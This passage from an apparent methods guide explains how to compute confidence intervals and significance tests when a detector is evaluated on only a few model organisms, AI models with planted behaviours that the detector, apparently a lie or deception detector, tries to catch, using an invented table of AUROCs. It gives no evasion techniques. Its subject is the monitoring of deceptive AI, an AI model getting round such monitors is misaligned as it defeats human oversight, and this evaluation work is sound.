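Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argues that evaluators should regard the questions in a benchmark as a sample from a much larger population of possible questions. If they draw questions in groups, such as several about one passage of text, they should use clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. With $n$ questions, where $s_{i,c}$ is the score on question $i$ in group $c$ and $\bar s$ is the mean score, Miller's formula is equivalent to

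$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i (s_{i,c}-\bar s)\Big)^2}$$

The inner sum adds the deviations within a group before squaring. If a model does well on some questions about a passage and badly on others, the deviations largely cancel. If it does badly on all of them, they accumulate and the standard error grows.

Miller computed clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions in 588 groups, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. Squaring the ratio gives a design effect of 9.3, so the questions gave about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats each of 250 mathematics problems in several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, a reading test with only three or four questions per passage. A detector study has far fewer groups and far more observations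 in each, so its correction can be much larger. In the invented example, the standard error is 0.042, about six times the 0.007 computed from the transcripts alone.

With so few groups, the clustered formula gives slightly too small a result. For the eight organisms weighted equally, it gives 0.039 instead of 0.042, because it in effect divides the sum of squared deviations by 8, while the usual standard deviation divides it by 7.

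Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, discuss comparing two statistical models by leaving out whole groups. If each group yields a single joint score, they expect the behavior of the uncertainty estimates to depend on the number of groups, not the number of observations. An AUROC for each organism is such a score. If each observation has its own score, they expect the ratio of within-group to between-group variation to matter as well. They present these expectations as assumptions that need further research, so this is weaker support than the variance formula, though it favors the same conclusion.

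Researchers can sometimes reduce the between-organism variance without building more organisms, because part of it may come from the test prompts, for instance if G happened to get harder ones than A. Qiu found a similar effect on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, after grouping the problems by subject and difficulty. When each draw took all its problems from 12 of the 35 groups, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 58% of the time. When every draw had the same mix of subjects and difficulties, they contained it 99% of the time. Giving every organism the same prompts, as far as its planted behaviour allows, would remove this part of the variance but not the part that comes from the behaviours themselves.

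### When more transcripts do help

Extra transcripts help while each organism's score is still noisy. With 20 transcripts per organism, the noise in the invented example would have a standard deviation of about 0.10, nearly as large as the real differences between organisms. Miller's rule is to keep sampling until the noise variance is small compared with the variance between units (here, organisms). With 500 transcripts per organism, the noise variance is 0.0004, about 3% of the 0.0135 variance between organisms, so more transcripts would make the mean only slightly more precise.

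Deciding whether a single organism counts as a success or a failure can take more transcripts. E's AUROC of 0.78 is just under the failure threshold of 0.80. If 0.78 is its true value, noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 would push the measured value above 0.80 about 16% of the time, and E would count as a success. With 2,000 transcripts the noise halves and the chance falls to about 2%. Misclassifying E matters because it is one of only three failures on which to test the flag. More transcripts from G would help much less, since its AUROC of 0.66 is already seven standard deviations below the threshold.

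The flag's result on E is also close, with a flag rate of 0.35 against a threshold of 0.30. If 0.35 is the true rate and the transcripts are independent, a sample of 50 transcripts would have more than a one in four chance of missing the threshold. With 500, the chance is about 1%.

Confirming a very low false-positive rate also takes many transcripts. If a detector wrongly flags a share $p$ of honest transcripts, the chance of seeing no false alarm in $n$ independent ones is $(1-p)^n$. Kaur applies this formula to harmful outputs and finds that it takes 299 trials to bring the chance of seeing none below 5% when the true rate is 1%, and 2,995 when it is 0.1%. A developer who wants to confirm fewer than one false alarm per thousand conversations on a particular model therefore needs thousands of honest transcripts from it. Setting the novelty cut-off takes many transcripts too. If only 1%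 of familiar transcripts may exceed it, a reference set of 100 has just one transcript above the cut-off, compared with 100 in a set of 10,000.

These counts assume independent trials, and Kaur points out that clustering makes a clean result more likely at any given rate. A low average can also hide differences between organisms. Suppose a detector is tested on 500 honest transcripts from each of eight organisms, and raises ten false alarms on one organism and none on the other seven. The overall false alarm rate is 0.25%, but the rate is 2% for that one organism and zero for the rest.

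## How should a confidence interval over organisms be calculated?

A confidence interval over organisms has to account for the other organisms researchers could have built, as well as the other transcripts they could have drawn. The methods below all use the eight AUROCs in the invented table, which have a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.118.

| Method | 95% interval for the mean AUROC | Main assumptions about the eight AUROCs |
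|---|---|---|
| t interval | 0.75 to 0.95 | Independent and roughly normal |
| Bootstrap over organisms | 0.77 to 0.92 | Independent, and varied enough to stand in for all organisms |
| Sign-flip test, inverted | 0.745 to 0.945 | Independent and symmetric about the mean |
| Hierarchical Bayesian model, flat prior on the spread | 0.74 to 0.96 | Independent and normal |
| Hierarchical Bayesian model, prior favouring a small spread | 0.78 to 0.92 | Independent and normal, probably with little spread |
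| t interval with the Nadeau–Bengio correction | 0.71 to 0.99 | Roughly normal, with a correlation of 1/8 between folds |

Only the last row allows for the fact that the folds share training organisms.

### The t interval

The t interval takes the mean of the $k$ AUROCs, their standard deviation $s$, and a multiplier from the t distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom:

$$\hat\mu\pm t_{k-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{k}}$$

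For eight organisms the multiplier is 2.365, so the interval is 0.85 ± 2.365 × 0.042, or 0.75 to 0.95. The multiplier is larger than the 1.96 used for very many organisms because eight values give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. If AUROCs are normally distributed, a sample standard deviation of 0.118 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.08 to 0.24. Using 1.96 would give an interval of 0.77 to 0.93, and such intervals would contain the true mean about 91% of the time instead of 95%.

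Normality is a doubtful assumption for AUROCs, which cannot exceed 1. In the invented table, five values lie between 0.88 and 0.97 and the other three are well below them. Having 500 transcripts per organism does not solve this, even though averages over many observations tend towards a normal distribution. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) explain why in *Cluster-Robust Inference*. Economists call groups of related observations clusters, and there is a theory that justifies the t interval for a few large clusters. But it requires the observations within a cluster to be only weakly dependent, which rules out even the simplest model in which each cluster has its own shift up or down, such as the previous section's $A_i=\mu+b_i+e_i$. More transcripts make the noise $e_i$ smaller and closer to normal, but they don't change the distribution of $b_i$, the real difference between organism $i$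 and the average.

### Resampling the organisms

The bootstrap avoids a formula by treating the eight organisms as the whole population. The researcher draws eight organisms from the table with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all, and computes their mean AUROC. One draw might be A, A, C, D, F, G, G and H, with a mean of 0.84. After 10,000 draws, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the means form the interval, here about 0.77 to 0.92.

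The interval is too narrow for two reasons. Drawing from the eight values reproduces their variance with a divisor of 8, where an unbiased estimate would divide by 7, so the spread is too small by a factor of √(7/8), or 0.94. The percentiles of the resampled means are also close to those of a normal distribution, at about 1.96 standard errors, and make no allowance for the uncertainty about the standard deviation itself. Together,

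$$\sqrt{\frac{7}{8}}\times\frac{1.96}{2.365}\approx 0.78$$

so the bootstrap interval is about a fifth narrower than the t interval. If the AUROCs were normal, it would contain the true mean about 89% of the time. The shortfall in width is 37% with five organisms and 12% with fifteen.

The percentile-t bootstrap, a refinement, computes a t statistic in every resample and uses the percentiles of those statistics in place of 2.365. In principle this deals with both causes, but with eight organisms, some resamples consist mostly of copies of one or two, and their very small standard errors produce extreme t statistics. MacKinnon and colleagues cannot recommend resampling whole clusters without reservation, because in simulations it sometimes rejects true hypotheses far too often and sometimes far too rarely.

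The researcher should resample the eight finished AUROCs rather than rerun the validation on each resample. If a resample includes organism G twice and a fold holds out only one copy, the other copy stays in the training data. Leaving out whole organisms is meant to prevent this leak.

### Flipping signs

A sign-flip test checks whether the mean AUROC could be some value $\mu_0$. In the procedure described in *Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2025), the researcher first subtracts $\mu_0$ from every AUROC. If the AUROCs are independent and distributed symmetrically around a true mean of $\mu_0$, each difference was as likely to be positive as negative, so flipping any of the signs gives an equally likely set of results. Eight organisms have 2⁸ = 256 sign patterns. The p-value is the share of patterns whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. Under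 these assumptions, the test is valid for any number of organisms.

Suppose $\mu_0$ is 0.5, the value expected from guessing. All eight differences are positive, so of the 256 possible sign patterns, only the observed one and the one with every sign flipped are as extreme. The p-value is 2/256, or 0.008.

With five organisms there are only 32 patterns. The observed one and its mirror image always count, so the two-sided p-value can't fall below 2/32 = 0.0625. Five organisms with AUROCs of 0.99 would give the same p-value as five with AUROCs of 0.55, and neither would be significant at the 5% level. A researcher who committed in advance to testing only for values above 0.5 could use the one-sided p-value of 1/32, or 0.031. Software can report p-values below these limits. MacKinnon and colleagues give a bootstrap formula that counts only the patterns strictly more extreme than the observed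 one. With five organisms that all score above 0.5, it would return a p-value of 0, and anyone who took this as significant would be using a test with a false-positive rate of 6.25%.

To turn the test into an interval, the researcher tries many values of $\mu_0$ and keeps those with a p-value above 0.05. For $\mu_0=0.74$, 12 of the 256 patterns are at least as extreme as the observed one, so the p-value is 0.047 and 0.74 is excluded. The remaining values run from 0.745 to 0.945, nearly the same as the t interval. With five organisms, no value is excluded, so the 95% interval is the whole range from 0 to 1.

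The symmetry assumption is doubtful for the same reason as normality, since AUROCs cluster near 1 with a tail of lower values. Ritzwoller and colleagues show that tests that assume symmetry are often approximately valid without it, but only as samples grow, so this result gives little assurance with eight organisms.

### What economists know about few clusters

When economists fit a regression to data from a handful of regions or schools, they use the wild cluster bootstrap, which extends sign flipping to regression. To test a coefficient, the researcher fits the regression with the coefficient fixed at its hypothesised value and keeps the residuals, the parts of the outcomes that the fit doesn't explain. The researcher then multiplies each cluster's residuals by a single random sign, adds them back to the fitted values, refits the regression and records the t statistic. Repeating this many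 times shows how large a t statistic chance alone would produce. For a plain mean over equally weighted organisms, using every sign pattern gives exactly the p-value of the sign-flip test, so the wild bootstrap doesn't change the interval for 0.85.

Simulations by Cameron, Gelbach and Miller in 2008 suggested that the wild bootstrap works with as few as five clusters, according to *The Wild Bootstrap with a Small Number of Large Clusters* (Canay, Santos and Shaikh, 2019). Earlier theory had covered only large numbers of clusters, but economists were already using the method with few. Slides from 2020 by Canay and colleagues list published economics papers that used it with 19, 13, 9 and 5 clusters.

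Canay and colleagues proved that the version of the test that compares coefficients without dividing them by their standard errors is valid with a small, fixed number of large clusters. The more common version, which uses t statistics, may reject true hypotheses slightly too often, by an amount that shrinks exponentially as clusters are added. Both results require the explanatory variables to have similar distributions in every cluster. *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019) states this as a requirement that the matrix $X^\top X$ of their squares and products be homogeneous across clusters. *Inference with few treated units* (2025) adds the conditions of approximate symmetry, balanced clusters and a separate intercept for each cluster.

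A regression across transcripts, such as one that relates the detector's score to transcript length, could meet these conditions if every organism produced transcripts of similar lengths. A regression of AUROC on whether the flag fired could not meet them, because the flag has one value per organism and so doesn't vary within a cluster. A separate intercept for each organism would absorb the flag's whole effect. *Inference with few treated units* discusses forming coarser clusters that contain both treated and untreated units. In the invented example, that would mean pairing each of the four flagged organisms with one of the four unflagged ones. The four pairs have 16 sign patterns, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.125.

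Clustered standard errors are least reliable when only one organism has the property being studied. Suppose H were the only organism trained by reinforcement learning, and a researcher estimated the effect of that training on transcript scores. The regression would fit H's average exactly, so H's residuals would sum to zero and contribute nothing to the clustered standard error. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that the standard error can then easily be too small by a factor of five or more. Adding organisms that lack the property doesn't correct this.

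They also reject any rule of thumb about how many clusters are enough. The usual methods are fairly reliable with 20 clusters in favourable cases but can fail with 200 in unfavourable ones. Reliability depends most on how much the clusters differ in size and other characteristics. In *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference*, MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2023) put the number needed at about 50 for balanced clusters, and propose replacing the usual standard error with a jackknife, which recomputes the estimate with each cluster left out in turn. In their simulations, the jackknife was often much more reliable when clusters were few or unequal. For a simple mean over organisms, it gives the same 0.042 used above. A detector study can avoid the problem of unequal sizes by giving each organism one AUROC and equal weight.

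### A hierarchical Bayesian model

A hierarchical model describes the organisms and the transcripts together. It uses the same equation, $A_i=\mu+b_i+e_i$, and assumes that $b_i$ and $e_i$ are normally distributed with standard deviations of $\tau$ and 0.02, respectively. The researcher chooses prior distributions for $\mu$ and $\tau$, which describe the values that were plausible before seeing the data. A computer then draws many pairs of $\mu$ and $\tau$ in proportion to how well they fit both the priors and the data. The middle 95% of the draws of $\mu$ form a credible interval.

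With so few organisms, the interval depends a good deal on the prior on $\tau$. A flat prior, which treats every value of $\tau$ as equally plausible, gives an interval of 0.74 to 0.96. A half-normal prior with a scale of 0.05 gives $\tau$ less than a 2% chance of exceeding 0.118, the standard deviation seen in the invented table, and narrows the interval to 0.78 to 0.92. Roth (2026) used this half-normal prior in *Which Leakage Types Matter?* for how much the effect of data leakage on AUROC varies between datasets. It was reasonable for leakage effects of a few hundredths, but it would be a poor choice for detectors that work on some organisms and fail on others. A researcher who reports a Bayesian interval from eight organisms should therefore state the prior on $\tau$ and show the result under at least one other prior.

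The best evidence for such models in AI evaluation is in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025). Under the central limit theorem (CLT), averages of many independent observations are approximately normal, which is the basis for intervals of ±1.96 standard errors. Bowyer et al. simulated evaluations with between 3 and 100 questions and known true accuracies, then counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy. Even with 100 independent questions, nominal 95% intervals from the CLT contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%. When a model answers every question correctly, the CLT interval shrinks to a single point, which is one reason the flag's 3 out of 3 needs an exact interval.

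They also simulated questions in groups, which is closer to the case of organisms. Clustered standard errors, which Miller proposed for this problem, still gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples. Only a hierarchical model had the right coverage. It gives each group its own accuracy, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible distribution between 0 and 1) whose mean is the overall accuracy. To fit the model, the researcher draws many pairs of values from the priors, each with an overall accuracy and a spread between groups. The researcher then weights each pair by the probability of the observed counts under that pair, and resamples the pairs by weight to get the interval.

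The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian model, because the simulated data came from the same priors that the model used. When Bowyer and colleagues generated the data differently, the model's coverage was generally still no worse than that of the CLT methods. Their clustered intervals used normal multipliers such as 1.96. They did not test a t interval on group averages, so their results are not evidence against one. The beta model applies to counts of right and wrong answers, so it would suit the share of transcripts that a detector classifies correctly at a fixed threshold, but not AUROC, which depends on pairs of transcripts.

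### Folds that share organisms

Because the eight detectors share most of their training organisms, their AUROCs tend to be too high or too low together. Let $v$ be the variance of one fold's AUROC over all the sets of organisms that researchers might have built, and $c$ the covariance between two folds. With one organism per fold, the variance of the mean is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{v}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\,c$$

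The usual estimate, $s^2/k$, has an expected value of $(v-c)/k$, which is smaller than the true variance of the mean by exactly $c$. Yousef (2019), in *Estimating the Standard Error of Cross-Validation-Based Estimators of Classification Rules Performance*, proves this for equal folds of any size and expects $c$ to be positive because similar training sets produce similar classifiers.

We can't estimate $c$ from the spread between folds. Suppose the eight organisms happen to be unusually informative, so that every detector scores 0.03 higher than it would with a typical set. The mean is then 0.03 too high, but the standard deviation is still 0.118, so we would need a second set of organisms to detect the error.

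Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no estimator computed from a single run of cross-validation gives an unbiased estimate of the variance of the cross-validation mean for every distribution of the data. An estimator of this variance is built from squares and products of the folds' AUROCs. The expected value of a square is $v+\mu^2$, and the expected product of two different folds' AUROCs is $c+\mu^2$. To match the formula above, the squares need a total weight of $1/k$ and the products a total weight of $(k-1)/k$. These weights add up to 1, so the estimator's expected value includes an extra $\mu^2$. Subtracting the square of the observed mean doesn't fix this, because the weighted sum is itself the square of the observed mean, so the result is always zero.

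The Nadeau–Bengio correction uses a guess for the correlation between two folds. It sets the correlation equal to the share of the data in each test set (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026, *Crossing the Validation Crisis*), which is 1/8 for eight organisms. This raises the standard error from 0.042 to 0.061 and widens the t interval to 0.71–0.99. For 5 to 15 organisms, the correction multiplies the interval's width by 1.44 to 1.50.

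It is easy to apply with few organisms, but the correlation may not be close to 1/8. If the guess were right, averaging over many random splits with a fifth of the data in each test set could reduce the variance at most fivefold. Eve and colleagues measured reductions of up to about elevenfold after 20 splits, which suggests that the correlation can be much lower than the guess. However, their measure leaves out the variance from training on different data. They also worked with random splits of single datasets, and nobody has measured the correlation for organisms.

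Other remedies need more organisms:

- **Nested cross-validation**, from Bates and colleagues, runs a second cross-validation inside the training data of each fold and checks how far its estimate is from the result on the held-out fold. Part of that gap is ordinary noise in the held-out fold, which the method estimates from the variation within the fold and subtracts. A fold with a single organism has no variation between organisms to measure. With two organisms per fold there are only four folds, and each noise estimate rests on two values.
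- **A central limit theorem for cross-validation**, proved by Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020) in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, justifies an ordinary normal interval if the learning algorithm is stable, meaning that replacing one training case hardly changes the errors. Replacing one organism out of seven may change a detector a lot, and the theorem describes what happens as the number of cases grows without limit. Its target is also narrower, namely the average error of the particular detectors in the folds. Intervals with guarantees at any sample size do exist, but the narrowest one that Bayle and colleagues tried was 91 times as wide as their widest normal interval.
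- **Smaller training sets** make an unbiased estimate possible. Fuchs, Hornung and colleagues (2013), in *A U-Statistic Estimator for the Variance of Resampling-Based Error Estimators*, show that one exists if the sample is at least twice the size of the training set plus two. Leaving out one organism at a time can never satisfy this. With eight organisms, each detector could learn from at most three, and the result would describe detectors trained on three.

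A researcher can also remove the problem by training the detector only on data that doesn't come from the organisms, such as the instructed lies that Cooney and colleagues used. All eight organisms then test the same detector, and no folds share training data. The t interval needs no correction, and it describes that particular detector rather than an average over detectors that might have been trained.

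### How often the intervals are right

The usual confidence intervals can be too narrow. Bates and colleagues simulated a classification problem with 90 cases and 1,000 features, where nominal 90% intervals from ten-fold cross-validation missed the true error 31% of the time. The intervals would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach 90% coverage.

Roth ran the largest test, on about 1,800 real datasets. For each one, Roth set half the rows aside, ran five-fold cross-validation on the rest with three kinds of classifier, and checked whether the nominal 95% interval for the AUROC contained the value measured on the rows set aside. Intervals based on 1.96 standard errors contained that value 55% of the time, and t intervals 70%. In a second comparison, with two of the classifiers and more interval methods, the Nadeau–Bengio correction achieved 76% coverage. A bootstrap that reran the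 whole cross-validation on resampled rows achieved 67% for logistic regression and only 22% for decision trees. Roth attributes the 22% to the instability of trees, but another cause may be duplicated rows that ended up in both the training and test folds. In another of Roth's experiments, decision trees gained more from such duplicates than almost any other method.

The best method reached 87% coverage. Its interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the fold results, without dividing the standard deviation by √k. In the invented example, the interval runs from 0.62 to the maximum of 1. But it doesn't get narrower as organisms are added, so its better coverage with five folds doesn't justify using it with fifteen.

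The low percentages are partly a result of how Roth checked the intervals. The rows set aside are also a sample, about as large as the one used for cross-validation, so the AUROC measured on them is noisy. If the two halves had equal and independent noise, even a correct 95% interval would contain the measured value only about 83% of the time. This explains only part of the gap between 55% and 95%. The percentages also can't be applied to a detector study, because the folds were random portions of one dataset, whereas organisms differ in kind. The order of the methods is more informative than the percentages. For eight organisms, a sensible report would give both the t interval of 0.75 to 0.95 and the corrected interval of 0.71 to 0.99, to show how much the overlap between folds might matter.

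### An interval for the next organism

All of these intervals are for the mean over many organisms. A developer with one new model to check wants to know how the detector will do on that model, which calls for a prediction interval:

$$\hat\mu\pm t_{k-1}\,s\,\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{k}}$$

The 1 under the root accounts for the variation of a single new organism, and the $1/k$ accounts for the uncertainty about the mean. In the invented example, this gives 0.85 ± 0.30, or from about 0.55 to the maximum of 1. The detector might be nearly perfect on the next organism or little better than guessing. Building more organisms would narrow the interval only slightly. Even with an unlimited number, it would run from about 0.62 to 1 if the standard deviation stayed at 0.118.

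Prediction intervals depend more on the shape of the distribution than intervals for a mean do, because they describe a single value, with no averaging to smooth it out. A formula that gives an upper end of 1.15 before it is cut off at 1 plainly assumes the wrong shape, since AUROC can't exceed 1. An alternative is to convert each AUROC $A$ to its log odds, $\log(A/(1-A))$, compute the interval on that scale, and convert back. This gives 0.37 to 0.99, with a lower end that is now worse than guessing. Eight organisms are too few to show which interval is better. A cruder estimate needs no assumption about shape. If the ninth organism comes from the same population as the first eight, it has a one in nine chance of scoring lowest, which here means below 0.66.

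Which interval to use depends on the decision. A team choosing between two detectors for use on many future models should compute the difference between them on each organism and put a t interval around the mean difference. Organisms that are hard for one detector are often hard for the other, so taking differences cancels much of the variation. The prediction interval is needed if a team wants to count a low detector score as evidence that its next model is safe. The mean of 0.85 is above the failure threshold of 0.80, but under the normal model the next organism has about a 35% chance of falling below the threshold.

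## How firmly can a few organisms show that a flag predicts failure?

If the detector would fail on about a third of new organisms, a developer needs a way to tell which ones. The flag in the invented example seems to do this well. It fires on E, G and H, where the detector fails, and on only one of the five organisms where the detector works. But four standard analyses of these results give different answers about how strong the evidence is.

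| Analysis | All eight organisms | Without H |
|---|---|---|
| Exact 95% intervals for the flag's rates | Sensitivity 3 of 3 (29% to 100%); false alarms 1 of 5 (0.5% to 72%) | Sensitivity 2 of 2 (16% to 100%); false alarms unchanged |
| Fisher's exact test | p = 0.07 one-sided, 0.14 two-sided | p = 0.14 either way |
| Ranking organisms by flag rate | AUROC 14/15; p = 0.04 one-sided, 0.07 two-sided | AUROC 9/10; p = 0.10 one-sided, 0.19 two-sided |
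| Correlation between flag rate and detector AUROC | −0.73 (−0.95 to −0.05); p = 0.04 two-sided | −0.63 (−0.94 to 0.24); p = 0.13 two-sided |

The last column keeps the other seven organisms' results unchanged, although removing H would also change the training data in their folds.

### Sensitivity and false alarms

A 95% exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval contains every true rate that gives at least a 2.5% chance of a count as high as the one observed or higher, and at least a 2.5% chance of one as low or lower. If the flag's true sensitivity is $s$ and the organisms are independent, it catches all three failures with probability $s^3$. Setting $s^3=0.025$ gives $s=0.29$, the lower end of the interval. The upper end is 1, because a flag that never misses would catch all three.

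For false alarms, let $f$ be the true rate on organisms that the detector handles. The upper end of the interval is the rate at which one false alarm or none in five would have a 2.5% chance:

$$(1-f)^5+5f(1-f)^4=0.025$$

This gives $f=0.72$. The lower end is the rate at which one or more would have a 2.5% chance, so $1-(1-f)^5=0.025$ and $f=0.005$.

The two intervals overlap from 29% to 72%. A flag that fired at random on half of all organisms would have a rate of 50%, which is inside both intervals, so the intervals alone don't rule out a useless flag.

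Bowyer and colleagues consider exact intervals unnecessarily wide, and recommend either the Wilson interval, which adjusts the normal approximation, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. For 3 out of 3, the Wilson interval starts at 3/(3 + 1.96²), or 44%, and the Bayesian one runs from 40% to 99%. These intervals have about the right coverage on average, but not at every true sensitivity. If the true sensitivity were 43%, the flag would catch all three failures 8% of the time, and the Wilson interval would exclude the true value. The exact interval misses the true value at most 5% of the time, whatever that value is. That guarantee justifies some extra width when the worst mistake is to overstate how many failures a flag catches.

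A developer whose new model has not set off the flag wants to know instead how often the detector fails on unflagged models. In the invented table, it fails on none of the four unflagged organisms, which gives an exact interval of 0% to 60% for the failure rate. This rate also depends on the mix of organisms. If researchers had built more organisms that defeat the detector, it would probably fail on a larger share of the unflagged ones, even with the same flag sensitivity.

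False alarms like the one on D also occur with real data. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) examines four datasets on which classifiers for tabular data lost less than about 4.8 percentage points of accuracy, the paper's threshold for harm. All five standard shift detectors it tried, including Mahalanobis distance, still separated the new data from the old with an AUROC of at least 0.9. The new data were different, but the difference did little harm. The paper chose these four datasets because they had this pattern, so they don't show how common it is.

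### Fisher's exact test

Fisher's exact test compares the two rates directly. Fisher (1956), in *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea*, explains how to design an experiment to test a woman's claim that she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. In the classic version, she tastes eight cups, knowing that four had the milk first, and has to pick out those four. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so someone who is guessing gets them all right with probability 1/70.

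The flag also marked four of the eight organisms. Of the 70 possible sets of four, five contain E, G and H, because the fourth can be any of the other five organisms. A flag that chose four organisms at random would therefore catch all three failures with probability 5/70, or 0.071, which is the one-sided p-value. Another five sets contain none of the failures, and would be equally strong evidence that the flag marks the wrong organisms. A two-sided test includes these sets too, so its p-value is 10/70, or 0.14. As with the sign-flip test, the one-sided value is valid only if researchers chose it in advance.

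The flag caught all three failures while firing on four organisms, which gives the lowest one-sided p-value possible with those counts, 0.071. Fisher's test is conservative here because it compares this result only with outcomes in which the flag fires on exactly four organisms. The tea taster knew how many cups to pick, but the number of organisms flagged was not fixed in advance.

Boschloo's test drops that restriction and fixes only the number of failing organisms. Suppose a useless flag fires on every organism with the same probability $q$. It catches all three failures and raises at most one false alarm with probability

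$$q^3\left[(1-q)^5+5q(1-q)^4\right]$$

The largest value this can take is 0.024, when $q$ is about 0.48. The one-sided p-value is therefore 0.024, a third of Fisher's.

Bowyer and colleagues also call Fisher's test overly conservative for small samples and prefer a Bayesian comparison. With uniform priors on both rates, the probability that the flag fires more often on failing organisms than on working ones is

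$$1-\frac{2\cdot3\cdot4\cdot5}{7\cdot8\cdot9\cdot10}=0.976$$

Altham showed in 1969 that Fisher's test matches a Bayesian analysis with extremely pessimistic priors. Here, those priors would start from the assumption that the flag never fires on failures and always fires on working organisms. With these priors, the probability that the flag is no better than useless is 0.071, exactly Fisher's one-sided p-value. Since the same eight organisms can give 0.071 or 0.024 depending on the test, the researcher has to choose one before seeing the table.

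### Order and distance

Fisher's test uses only whether each flag rate is above 0.30, so H's 0.75 counts the same as E's 0.35. A ranking keeps more of the information. There are 15 pairs of one failing and one working organism, and the failing one has the higher flag rate in all of them except E against D. The flag's AUROC for picking out failures is therefore 14/15, or 0.93. (This AUROC compares organisms, whereas the detector's compares transcripts.)

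If flag rates had nothing to do with failure, any three of the eight organisms would be equally likely to be the failing ones, which gives 56 possible sets. Only two sets score 14/15 or better: D, G and H (15/15), and the actual set, E, G and H (14/15). The one-sided p-value is 2/56, or 0.036. Fisher's test counts four sets, because any three of D, E, G and H would all be above the cut-off. The ranking also uses the order of flag rates above the cut-off, so it excludes the two sets that leave out G or H, the organisms with the highest rates.

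A correlation also drops the failure threshold and uses the detector's actual AUROCs. With $x$ for the flag rate and $y$ for the detector's AUROC, Pearson's correlation is

$$r=\frac{\sum(x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum(x_i-\bar x)^2\,\sum(y_i-\bar y)^2}}=\frac{-0.1618}{\sqrt{0.5058\times0.0976}}=-0.73$$

The negative sign is what a useful flag should produce, with more flagging where the detector does worse. For an interval, the researcher converts $r$ to a scale on which its distribution is closer to normal:

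$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}=-0.925,\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{k-3}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt5}=0.447$$

The 95% interval for $z$ is −0.925 ± 1.96 × 0.447, or −1.80 to −0.05. Converting back gives a correlation between −0.95 and −0.05, so the negative relationship could be anywhere from almost perfect to almost absent.

This analysis has the smallest two-sided p-value in the table, partly because it uses the most information. It distinguishes E, which misses the failure threshold by 0.02, from G, which misses it by 0.14. But it assumes that the two quantities are jointly normal, which is doubtful for AUROCs. Spearman's correlation avoids that assumption by using only the ranks. It is −0.74, with a two-sided p-value just under 0.05, so the result does not depend on the exact distances.

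A developer can't work out from either correlation how many failures the flag would miss. The −0.73 also doesn't show that a higher flag rate predicts a worse detector throughout the range. It comes mainly from the gap between the failing and working groups, and among the five organisms on which the detector works, the correlation is +0.14. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, simulated two groups with no correlation inside either one and showed that moving the groups apart creates a correlation in the pooled data. They call such correlations spurious, which is too harsh here because the flag is supposed to reveal the gap between the groups. But the data give no reason to treat a flag rate of 0.75 as a worse sign than 0.60.

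### When the result rests on one organism

Without H, the correlation weakens to −0.63 and its interval includes zero. The p-values from Fisher's one-sided test and the ranking also rise, mainly because H is one of only three failures. Its distance from the other organisms affects only the correlation. Leaving out D strengthens the correlation to −0.94, while leaving out any of the other six weakens it to between −0.67 and −0.74. With seven organisms, a correlation has to be stronger than 0.75 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, so the result stays significant only when D is the organism left out.

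Outliers can distort a correlation much more than this. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, studied automatic scores for machine translation, which researchers had validated by their correlation with human ratings. Across 22 English–German systems, one score had a correlation of 0.92 with the ratings, but only −0.01 without the two systems that were much worse than the rest. The score could identify very bad systems but was no use for comparing the others.

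Correlations from small samples were unstable even without outliers. Among German–English systems, BLEU, a widely used score, had a perfect positive correlation with human ratings on the systems ranked second to fifth but a perfect negative one on the top four, even though the two sets share three systems.

Mathur and colleagues identified outliers by dividing each system's distance from the median human rating by 1.483 times the median of all such distances. They discarded any system for which the result was above 2.5. For the detector's AUROCs in the invented example, the same calculation gives 2.4 for G and 1.9 for H, so neither would be discarded. The rule uses only the human ratings because a system that a score gets badly wrong is important evidence about the score. For the same reason, a researcher should not remove D to improve the flag's result, but can report how much the correlation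 changes when each organism is left out.

With few organisms, a significant correlation will also always look strong. Makin and Orban de Xivry repeatedly drew samples of 15 cases from two unrelated variables. The correlations that reached significance by chance were roughly 0.5 to 0.75 in size, compared with 0.2 to 0.25 for samples of 100. With eight organisms, a correlation must be stronger than 0.71 to be significant, so −0.73 is close to the weakest significant result possible.

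The correlation between novelty and failure can also have the opposite sign from the one expected. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) trained detectors of AI-written text on ChatGPT's answers and tested them on five other language models. It measured how far each model's text was from ChatGPT's in an embedding space, where similar texts lie close together, and compared the distances with the drop in detector AUROC. All the correlations were negative, from −0.30 to −0.44, although more distant models should have been harder to detect. Two Qwen models were closest to ChatGPT and caused the largest drops, so a novelty flag based on this distance would have flagged the wrong models.

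The p-values overstate the strength of this evidence. The strongest correlation had a p-value of 0.027, which matches a test on 25 independent cases, one for each pairing of five detectors with five models. But each model's distance was the same for every detector, so there were only five distances. With five models, a rank correlation has a two-sided p-value below 0.05 only if the two rankings match exactly or are exactly reversed.

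### The limit set by the number of failures

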